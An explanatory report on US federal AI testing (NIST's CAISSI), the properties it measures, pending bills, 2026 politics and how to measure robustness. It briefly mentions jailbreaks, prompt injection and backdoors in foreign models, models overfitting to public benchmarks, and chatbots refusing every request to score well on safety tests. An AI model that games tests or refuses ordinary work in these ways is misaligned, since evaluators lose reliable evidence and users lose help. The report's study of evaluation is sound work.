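# Federal research centres for AI robustness, resilience and safety, and the route from their research to technical standards

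## What these centres are, and what robustness, resilience and safety mean

A federal centre for AI reliability is a government laboratory that tests AI systems, develops better testing methods, and helps turn those methods into technical standards. The United States has one small centre of this kind, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI has no statute of its own, and since 2024 members of Congress have introduced several bills that would establish such a centre in law.

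### Why a government would test AI systems

AI companies already test their own systems and know them better than any outsider does, so a public laboratory needs a purpose beyond repeating their tests.

Part of the answer is that measurement is a public good. Once somebody has worked out a sound way to measure a property, everyone can use it without using it up. The firm that paid for the work collects only a fraction of the benefit, so firms will probably spend too little on it. The Commerce Department's May 2024 plan for CAISSI's predecessor rested on a similar diagnosis. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists among the problems a lack of standardised metrics for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and underdeveloped testing methods.

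ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. NIST can test AI and share the results, but it has almost no power to prescribe national standards.

The public-good argument holds only if the laboratory publishes. According to ABC News, CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August 2026 Congress began to ask why. NIST did publish a draft CAISSI guideline on 24 November. But the White House also withheld the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists'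 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs just because they trust an institution, without evidence that others can verify. That applies to government laboratories as well as companies.

A separate reason is to make results comparable between firms. An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system that yields evidence about a stated property. A company that evaluates its own model chooses the questions, settings and scoring, so a buyer cannot compare its results with those of another company that did the same. To make the results comparable, somebody has to run both models through the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

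DualChem is a recent example of a benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI. Its 600 chemistry questions have answers that could be used for good or harm. It is meant to help measure uplift, which is how much more people can accomplish with an AI system than without one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

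Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the particular questions and score well without the underlying skill. Fenkell's company sells evaluations, so his claim calls for some caution, but the reasoning does not depend on who gives it. NIST has applied the same idea in another programme, which grades models on data exclusive to it (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A public tester can also publish comparisons that would look self-serving from a competitor. Senator Budd's office (2026) cited the centre's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in a letter about White House limits on the centre.

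Another argument for government testing is that a company cannot easily check whether its model would help with an attack whose details are classified. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the offices responsible, with the National Security Agency in the lead. NIST is not among them and has a part only in a separate task, a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's remit is to lead "unclassified evaluations". The need for classified knowledge is therefore a good argument for testing by government but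 a weaker one for testing at NIST, where it holds only as far as the security agencies share what they know. They may still share something useful, as the government did when it chose chemistry as DualChem's subject.

### NIST and CAISSI

NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and standards. Its laboratories cover physics, materials, engineering, communications and information technology. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that other laboratories use to check their measurements, runs time services, accredits testing laboratories and keeps the National Vulnerability Database of software flaws. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's retitled topic page for AI, describes the agency's AI work as research, testing, developing guidelines and standards, and helping to put good practice into use. Two parts of NIST, CAISSI and the older Information Technology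 Laboratory, share that work.

CAISI is a small centre with an annual budget of $10 million. Its declared role is to be industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Under the earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after public release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors (deliberately planted hidden behaviour), helps to write guidelines, and represents American interests abroad.

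The centre has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) gave it the job of leading the government's work on "AI safety and trust", above all by evaluating the most advanced models. On 3 June 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its change to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new list of purposes. The list mentions security repeatedly but never uses the words "safety", "reliability", "robustness" or "resilience". The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion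 among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. By late October the centre was called CAISSI. Its list of purposes is the 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of the Information Technology Laboratory.

Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 change meant. Carvao (2025) thought that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the "core mission" continuing under a new name (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The texts partly support both views. The centre kept its testing of the most capable models and its promise to help with standards, but it dropped work on authenticating AI-generated content and added the assessment of adversaries'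 systems. The focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March were adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. CAISI's stated purposes leave out much of the work that a centre for reliability and resilience would do.

### Five properties and their definitions

The properties such a centre would study all have official definitions, but these differ slightly. NIST's definitions are in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is now revising. NIST took most of them from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published as TS 5723 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two bodies' joint committee on AI uses other wordings in its own documents, chiefly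 the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. These wordings appear side by side in the committee's working page, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*

NIST and TS 5723 define reliability as doing what is required "without failure" for a stated time under stated conditions. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as "consistent intended behaviour and results", without mentioning time or conditions, so a tester has much less to measure.

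Small differences in wording matter most in the definition of robustness. NIST, again following TS 5723, defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The ISO/IEC 22989 definition ends with "under any circumstances" instead. No test covers every circumstance, so a laboratory that took the ISO/IEC wording literally could never report that a system was robust, only that it had not failed yet. Under the NIST wording, the laboratory has to state which circumstances it tried. A usable reading is that a robust system keeps performing acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those expected, including when someone changes them on purpose.

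NIST, adapting TS 5723, calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or can maintain its functions and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. NIST also describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function. ISO/IEC 22989 includes only recovery and adds that it should be quick. How much function a system loses and how long it takes to recover are separate measurements, so the fuller definition has three parts: withstanding the event, limiting the loss, and returning to normal.

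NIST's chapter defines security as maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. NIST cites no ISO source for this definition. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 24028 takes a narrower one from the software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25010: protecting information so that people and other systems get only the access their authorisation allows. NIST counts resilience as part of security, which also includes ways of avoiding and fending off attacks. Resilience can be tested without the adversary that security requires, for example by a power cut.

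NIST and TS 5723 consider a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. TR 24028 uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Someone has to decide which risks are tolerable, because measurement cannot determine this. NIST likewise leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds for all these properties to human judgment.

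### One system, several ways to fail

To see how robustness, resilience and safety differ, suppose a city uses an AI system on its emergency line. The system listens to each caller, gives the call a priority, and passes it to a human dispatcher, who sends the ambulance.

Engineers test the system on heavy accents, bad phone lines, background shouting and callers who lie to get faster help, and its rankings hardly get worse. It is robust over that range of conditions, but it is not resilient. When a storm cuts off the data centre, the system goes down for four hours, the queue of waiting calls is lost, and nobody has arranged for calls to go straight to the dispatchers.

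Now suppose that the system runs for a year without an outage and does exactly what its specification requires, which is to rank calls by how much pain the caller reports. A stroke may cause no pain, so every week the system puts some stroke calls at the back of the queue. The system is reliable, because it never fails in the sense of the definition, but it is not safe. It would pass verification, which confirms that a system meets its specification, but fail validation, which confirms that a system meets the needs of its intended use.

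A third version of the system ranks nothing and passes every call to a dispatcher. As long as there are enough dispatchers, it endangers nobody, so it meets the definition of safe. But it is useless, and a test that counted only dangerous rankings would give it full marks. Tests of chatbots can have the same problem, because the easiest way to score well on refusing harmful requests is to refuse every request. The models that Scale tested on DualChem had the opposite fault. They mostly answered questions even when they recognised them as possibly dual-use, and the researchers did not find the expected pattern of more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low.

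Security can fail while everything else holds. A thief copies a month of recorded calls, and not one ranking changes.

NIST warns that dealing with these characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and that improving one can weaken another, as can happen with accuracy and robustness. A single overall score for the emergency line would hide the differences the city needs to know about.

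### What binds whom

A centre's work can end up in several kinds of document, and people often call all of them "standards".

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Research finding | Researchers in a university, company or agency | Nobody |
| Benchmark | Whoever builds the test | Nobody, though scores are comparable only if testers keep to its tasks and scoring rule |
| Guideline | An agency such as NIST | Nobody |
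| Voluntary consensus standard | A standards body such as ISO, IEC or IEEE, under rules of openness, balance and appeal | Only those whom a contract or a law ties to it |
| Regulation | An agency with power from a statute | Everyone within its scope |

The chemistry work provides examples of the first rows. The finding is that models go on answering questions they have flagged, and the benchmark is DualChem. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft CAISSI guideline on how to evaluate uplift, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. If NIST finishes it, developers may ignore it without breaking any rule. The same is true of the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* calls a "voluntary resource".

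A standard differs from a guideline in who has agreed to it and usually in how precise it is. According to PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026), standards are useful because they turn broad objectives into defined technical requirements, common tests and evidence. For example, a requirement based on the objective "handle noisy calls well" would specify the noise level, the set of recordings and the largest acceptable drop in correct rankings. A city could then make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

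These centres mostly leave regulation to other bodies. Executive Order 14409 calls for binding directives on the cybersecurity of civilian federal systems, but its review of new models is voluntary for companies. Politicians still blur the distinction between binding and voluntary measures. When Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the centre had relied on voluntary cooperation. Carvao found the statement somewhat contradictory for a different reason, which was that Lutnick also promised to keep AI secure to national security standards.

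Turning a concern about AI systems into a document that anyone can use follows a natural order. The centre first needs a mandate that settles what it may test, with whose cooperation, and who may see the results. It then has to work out how to measure each property. For the emergency line, that might require a set of recorded calls, a stated range of noise, and a clock that starts when the power fails. Other people then have to check the measurement by repeating it and testing whether good scores go with good decisions on real calls. If the test passes these checks, it is worth taking to a standards body, whose members will argue over the thresholds. The test will need revision when the systems change or its questions leak into training data.

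## Setting the centre's mandate, powers and independence

CAISSI exists by executive decision. The Commerce Department set the centre's purposes, revised them in 2025, and could probably close it without Congress's approval. Congress has so far done little more than cap its funding. A founding statute would take some of these decisions away from the department. Its drafters would have to decide what the centre is for, how much it may spend, whom it may hire, what it may do with companies' confidential information, whether it must publish, and when its authority expires.

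### Four bills

Members of Congress have made these choices in four bills. The oldest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497). Section 101 of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, 2026) repeats it almost word for word but uses the name the centre had in April. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) revives a bill that the Senate Commerce Committee approved by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

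The most recent bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also co-sponsors H.R. 8516. The operative text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaces the bill's entire text and is dated three days before the House Science Committee approved the bill.

| | H.R. 9497 (2024) and H.R. 8516 (2026) | S. 3952 (2026) | H.R. 9363 (2026, committee text) |
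|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | American leadership in the reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety of AI | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems | Measuring AI risks, including those to national and economic security |
| Money authorised | $10 million for one year | No sum in the centre's section | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Special hires | Two more years for NIST's existing hiring power | A wider version of the existing power | Up to 15 experts outside normal pay rules |
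| End date | Six years after enactment | None for the centre, seven years for joint testbeds | Five years after enactment |
| Regulation | No new power for any agency | No new enforcement power | No power to regulate or enforce |
| Companies' information | No agency may use it to regulate the company | Only the company and the centre may see confidential content | No release without consent, and no use to regulate the company |
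| Publishing evaluations | No clause | NIST may release aggregated information | The director may publish |
| Scientific integrity | Federal integrity policies, with anonymous reporting of breaches | No clause in the centre's section | NIST's internal review, where the director finds it practicable |

None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9497 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Of the other three, H.R. 9363 has gone furthest. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records its introduction on 18 June and the committee's approval on 25 June, but no later action. H.R. 8516 went to seven House committees in April, and referral to that many usually slows a bill. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in February. Any of these three that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will also lapse.

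A bill that runs out of time can still pass as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress reliably passes and which often carries unrelated measures. The National AI Initiative Act, which the House bills would amend, was enacted as a division of the defence act for fiscal 2021. For fiscal 2027, the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists amendments to the House's defence bill, including two from Obernolte on road-to-rail logistics and pyrotechnic devices for turbojets. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one on forests. None has AI in its title, but the last, "Other Matters", could cover almost anything, so the titles do not show whether the centre is in the act.

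### From robustness and safety to security

The bills' long titles differ in emphasis. H.R. 9497 is a bill for American leadership in research on and evaluation of "the robustness, resilience, and safety of artificial intelligence systems". AIP describes the purpose of the newer bill, H.R. 9363, in nearly the same words but omits the three properties, leaving only "artificial intelligence systems". One heading in H.R. 9363 still reads "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", apparently left over from 2024.

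The lists of work differ in the same way. The measurement research in H.R. 9497 starts with definitions common to many sectors. It then covers how well systems withstand unexpected inputs and attacks, and ways to test a system throughout its life, including red teaming (structured attempts to make a system fail). It also includes reference use cases, each with criteria for judging the safety risk. This is close to a research programme for the five properties a reliability centre would study.

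H.R. 9363 would instead require the director to improve defences against seven named threats, including tampering with a model, copying it through its answers, jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). The director would also evaluate systems for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and compare American models with those of foreign adversaries. The words "safety" and "resilience" do not appear in the bill, and "robustness" appears only once, as an example area for standards work, alongside interpretability and data centre security.

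The 2024 bill has the centre coordinate with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science. H.R. 9363 removes the NSF from the list of agencies to consult and adds the intelligence agencies. It also drops the consortium of academic, industry and civil-society members that the other three bills would create, and the director need only "seek to consult" outsiders.

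S. 3952 falls somewhere between these. The centre's 17 functions include checking whether existing metrics work and documenting tools that assess reliability, accuracy and robustness. Another function, a toolkit for recovering from cybersecurity incidents, is fairly close to resilience. But the centre would also list high-priority occupations for training and examine how AI could help the government fight fraud. A centre with $10 million could not do all of this properly, and the bill does not rank the tasks.

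H.R. 9363 allows the centre's director to evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", so the director could choose to study robustness. H.R. 9497 leaves the choice of activities open but says that the head of NIST "shall" support research on reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety risks, which would help to defend that work when money is short. H.R. 9363 also contains mandatory duties, but most apply only to "covered" systems, meaning those with implications for national or economic security. A system that ranks calls on a city's emergency line would probably not be covered, so the director would be allowed but not required to test it.

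The narrower mandate is defensible. Section 22A of NIST's statute already gives its laboratories AI work on robustness, resilience and safety, and every House version directs the centre to avoid duplicating that work. The centre could sensibly handle security while the laboratories study reliability, but the laboratories' work would need separate funding, because the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 is for the centre.

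### Testing by consent

The four bills agree most closely on keeping model testing voluntary: companies would go on choosing whether to submit their models, as they do now. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, the Commerce Department said it had also renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. The centre's access therefore depends on both sides' goodwill, and either can revise the terms.

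A statute would mainly add a promise that a company's cooperation will not be used against it. H.R. 9497 bars every federal, state, local and tribal agency from using information a company shares with the centre to regulate that company. The reasoning is that a developer who expects test results to reach a regulator will hesitate to hand over the model. But if the centre learns from this information that a product is dangerous, the product's regulator may have to find the evidence again from another source.

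S. 3952 has a similar effect because it restricts who may see confidential content, perhaps more tightly than its drafters intended. Read literally, the bill would keep companies' material from the security agencies that the centre works with. It also sets up joint testbeds under NIST and the Energy Department but allows only the company and NIST to see confidential material from them, although Energy's laboratories would run many of the tests. A drafter who wants joint testing has to name every body that may hold the data.

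Another problem is that the consent rule in H.R. 9363 could skew what the centre publishes. The director may publish evaluations, but may not disclose anything a company supplied unless the company agrees. Because an assessment of an unreleased model relies heavily on material from its developer, some developers could block reports that embarrass them. The published record would then lean towards favourable findings and towards foreign models, which the centre can download and test without anyone's permission.

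### Money and people

The sums in the bills are authorisations, which permit spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

Press accounts differ on how this compares with the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's main office for testing frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the British institute "almost six times" the funding, while ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ mostly because Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, which includes the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. ABC News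 counts only the appropriation. These rough ratios imply similar British budgets, somewhat under $90 million and about $80 million respectively.

The one-eighth figure better reflects the centre's long-term position, because the loan covers only two years. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. By its figures, the institute has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee, so hiring alone would not close the gap.

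H.R. 9363 would raise the centre's budget to about a quarter of its British counterpart's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million a year at the committee's meeting, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources say the sum was constrained by a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre.

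The $100 million figure also appears in the Great American AI Act, a broad draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that they had not formally introduced. The draft would authorise that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also override many state AI laws, which in Transformer's view left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

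Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 special hires in H.R. 9363. The bill would let the Commerce secretary appoint these technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, because the centre competes with AI companies for the same few people. Fifteen would be a large addition to a small centre, but the limit applies to the kind of staff the centre finds hardest to recruit.

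### Where to put the centre

Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre out of NIST, and even out of the Commerce Department. Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce secretary "may" study a transfer within the department but is not required to. The secretary must send any such study to Congress.

NIST suits a centre whose tests are meant to become standards, because its measurement scientists already deal with standards bodies. Companies may also talk more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. The team is already at NIST, and Transformer describes it as widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on models at OpenAI. NIST's weakness is its low rank in government. Its findings have to pass through a department before they reach decision-makers, and nobody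 has to act on them.

A separate agency inside Commerce would be closer to the secretary. The Great American AI Act draft includes this option, and would have the centre license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Licensing is close to regulation, so it makes some sense to keep it away from NIST's laboratories, whose usefulness depends on being neutral. But the new agency would lose daily contact with those laboratories and would have to pay for its own administration. It would also stay within a department whose main purpose is economic growth, which, as Transformer notes, could conflict with the centre's safety work.

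The Energy Department has national-security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could run tests that NIST lacks the computers and clearances to run. But it is less suited to reliability work, and results from a classified laboratory are hard to use in a public standard.

The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, knows most about military use, but it is also a customer of AI developers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A centre inside the department would have been evaluating Anthropic's models while the department's leadership was in open dispute with the company. Lawmakers have also mentioned the State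 Department for its diplomatic expertise, though that seems relevant to only a small part of the centre's work.

NIST has the strongest claim to the work on robustness, resilience and standards, and Energy to classified testing. This suggests dividing the work instead of moving the centre, and S. 3952 contains the most detailed plan for doing so. Under the bill, NIST and Energy would jointly run a testbed programme in coordination with the NSF. NIST would contribute measurement methods, and the national laboratories would contribute computing power and, for the most dangerous capabilities, classified facilities. The programme would develop automated, reproducible tests in versions that need high, medium or low amounts of computing, so that a university or a small company could run some of them. FedScoop describes a similar programme in the Great American AI Act draft.

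The NSF's natural role is to support researchers outside government. It houses the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives academics computing power, data and tools. On the day it approved H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee also voted 29 to 0 to put that resource into law, Roll Call reports. Independent academics are most likely to find that a government test is wrong, but they need computing power to check it.

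Federally funded research centres are organisations that universities, companies or nonprofits run for the government under long-term contracts. They include most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Three of the bills cover them by using the term "Federal laboratory", which is legally defined to include them. They can handle classified material and have more freedom than an agency over hiring and pay, which makes them useful to a centre with a small staff. They also depend on their sponsoring agency for income, so they are not an independent check on it.

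### What happened in 2026

The White House removed Collin Burns four days after he took over CAISI in April 2026. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since, according to ABC News. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

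Executive Order 14409 followed in June. It overlaps with the centre's work by creating a classified benchmarking process led by the National Security Agency and a voluntary framework under which companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter said some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

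The Journal's report appeared the week after the president signed the order and relied on unnamed sources. According to the report, administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented the order. On 8 November, ABC News described the pause as still in force.

The centre stopped publishing reports that assess named models, but it was to continue testing models and sharing the results with other agencies. Work on methods has still been published. The draft guideline on evaluating uplift came out in November, and Scale AI, a private company, published DualChem and its scores under its own name after the centre was renamed in the autumn. ABC News wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which was too broad by the end of November. Outsiders can now read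 how CAISSI thinks uplift should be measured, but not what CAISSI itself found when it tested the latest models.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. In November, two former officials told ABC News that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the reports are right, one of the men who ordered the centre to stop publishing now supervises some of its senior staff, though the accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is.

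The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority either. One of its four leaders is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, and Transformer argues that it would also help insulate the centre from political influence. But none of the four bills gives the centre's head a fixed term, so the White House could have removed Burns under any of them. None requires the centre to publish its assessments. H.R. 9497 and H.R. 8516 come closest to a safeguard, with an integrity clause that ties the centre to a 2007 law meant to keep agencies from suppressing or distorting their scientists' findings. The clause would have given staff an anonymous way to object to the June order, but no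 power to publish. H.R. 9363, the bill with the best prospects, replaces that clause with NIST's ordinary publication review and lets the director decide how far the review is practicable.

### Secrecy, influence and evidence

The case for secrecy is serious. A detailed report on a capable model can show an attacker which model to choose, which safeguards failed, and how. According to the Journal, the June order came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies also share more information when they trust the recipient to keep it private.

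These reasons justify withholding test questions, working attacks and the details of failures. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the method, the fact that a test took place, or a general finding. S. 3952 is meant to separate the two by protecting confidential content while allowing NIST to release aggregated information with names removed. That may not achieve much with so few frontier developers. CAISI had announced agreements with five companies by May, and an average over five models either hides what a buyer needs to know or lets competitors guess which result belongs to which company.

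The argument for closeness to the White House is that distance has not served the centre well. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and officials had briefed Fall on its capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Supporters of the new arrangement told ABC News that being nearer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted by Reuters cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

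British experience gives this argument some support. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This comparison is limited evidence, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately, and the British institute should find more with almost six times the money. The British case does show that an institute can have access to the head of government and still have its findings made public.

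A law could also give the centre access to the White House without putting it under White House control. H.R. 9363 would give the centre's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The Commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would remain inside NIST. This arrangement would have helped Fall in the argument over Mythos without giving Cairncross any say over publication. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that the hope is for nonpartisan experts to set policy in the public's interest. Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one because the reports are unpublished.

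Members of a standards body have to agree that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and they can only do so if they can see how it works and repeat it. This is the main objection to secrecy for a centre that wants its work to lead to standards. Even if an agency has excellent classified evidence that a threshold is right, a manufacturer in another country or a city buying an emergency-line system cannot check that evidence. The order's classified benchmark may serve its purpose of helping the government identify which models to worry about, but it cannot become a consensus standard while it is classified.

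A related problem arises when one office both sets a threshold and judges who meets it. If a result is inconvenient, the office can adjust the threshold, and outsiders will see only that the model passed. Under the executive order, both the benchmark and the results are classified, so a company whose model counts as "covered" has little way to check whether a rival's model was treated the same. H.R. 9363 also partly combines the roles, since the centre would lead in defining which systems are covered and then evaluate them. However, the definition would be public, and other agencies would help write it.

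The Great American AI Act draft separates the roles more clearly, because licensed private auditors would examine the models and the centre would oversee the auditors. NIST has long experience of this arrangement from accrediting testing laboratories. However, the draft would require developers to hire an auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. If developers also choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient. Any separation of the roles between two bodies could also leave both too weak, because very few people can test a frontier model well. Combining the roles does limited harm while the centre has no power to regulate, but the conflict would become serious if a law or a contract made passing the centre's test a condition of sale.

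A duty to publish would be easier to write into law than a new agency. The House Republican Cloakroom's list includes an amendment, adopted by voice vote, that would require the Defense Department to release an unclassified summary of each semiannual report on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Congress could likewise require the centre to publish an unclassified summary of its assessment of each model, with the sensitive detail in a classified annex. The defence amendment applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which would let the department decline to publish on the grounds that it was impracticable, so a clause for the centre would need a firm deadline and a written reason for anything withheld.

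## Measuring robustness

To measure robustness, evaluators must first decide which changes in inputs or conditions count, how large those changes may be, and whether to score the system on its average performance or its worst failures. These choices can affect the score as much as switching to a different system would.

### From a definition to a test

The procedure has five steps. They are described here for the AI system that ranks calls on a city's emergency line.

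1. Fix the system and its conditions of use. The system includes the exact version of the model, its instructions, its settings and any software connected to it, because a change in any of these can change the result. The conditions include who calls, in which languages and over what kind of phone line.
2. Fix the set of changes that the system must tolerate, with limits. The set might include background noise up to a stated level, a list of accents, and different wordings of the same complaint. A change belongs in the set only if the right answer stays the same. If a caller says "he has stopped breathing" instead of "he is short of breath", the ranking ought to change.
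3. Choose the scoring. An average suits changes that happen by chance, such as noise. A worst-case score suits changes that somebody picks in order to cause a failure, such as a caller's lies.
4. Run the original inputs and the changed ones, several times each.
5. Report the score together with the system, the conditions, the set of changes and the scoring rule.

The result probably depends most on which changes are tested, so the supplier should not choose them alone. A supplier that trained its system on recordings of traffic noise will propose traffic noise as the test.

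### Average case and worst case

Accuracy under natural variation is the share of changed inputs that the system gets right, when the changes are a fair sample of those that occur in use. Some testers report it as a ratio. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and cap the result at 1. A system that ranks 90% of clear calls correctly and 81% of noisy ones scores 0.9. The ratio separates robustness from general skill, but it needs to be reported with the accuracy under normal conditions, because a system that is right half the time in both conditions scores 1.

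Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the system answers correctly under the most damaging change allowed. Suppose testers take 100 calls and make ten noisy versions of each. The system ranks 950 of the 1,000 recordings correctly, so its average accuracy is 95%. If all 50 errors are on five calls, its worst-case accuracy is also 95%. If they are on 50 different calls, its worst-case accuracy is 50%, because the system ranks one version of half the calls incorrectly.

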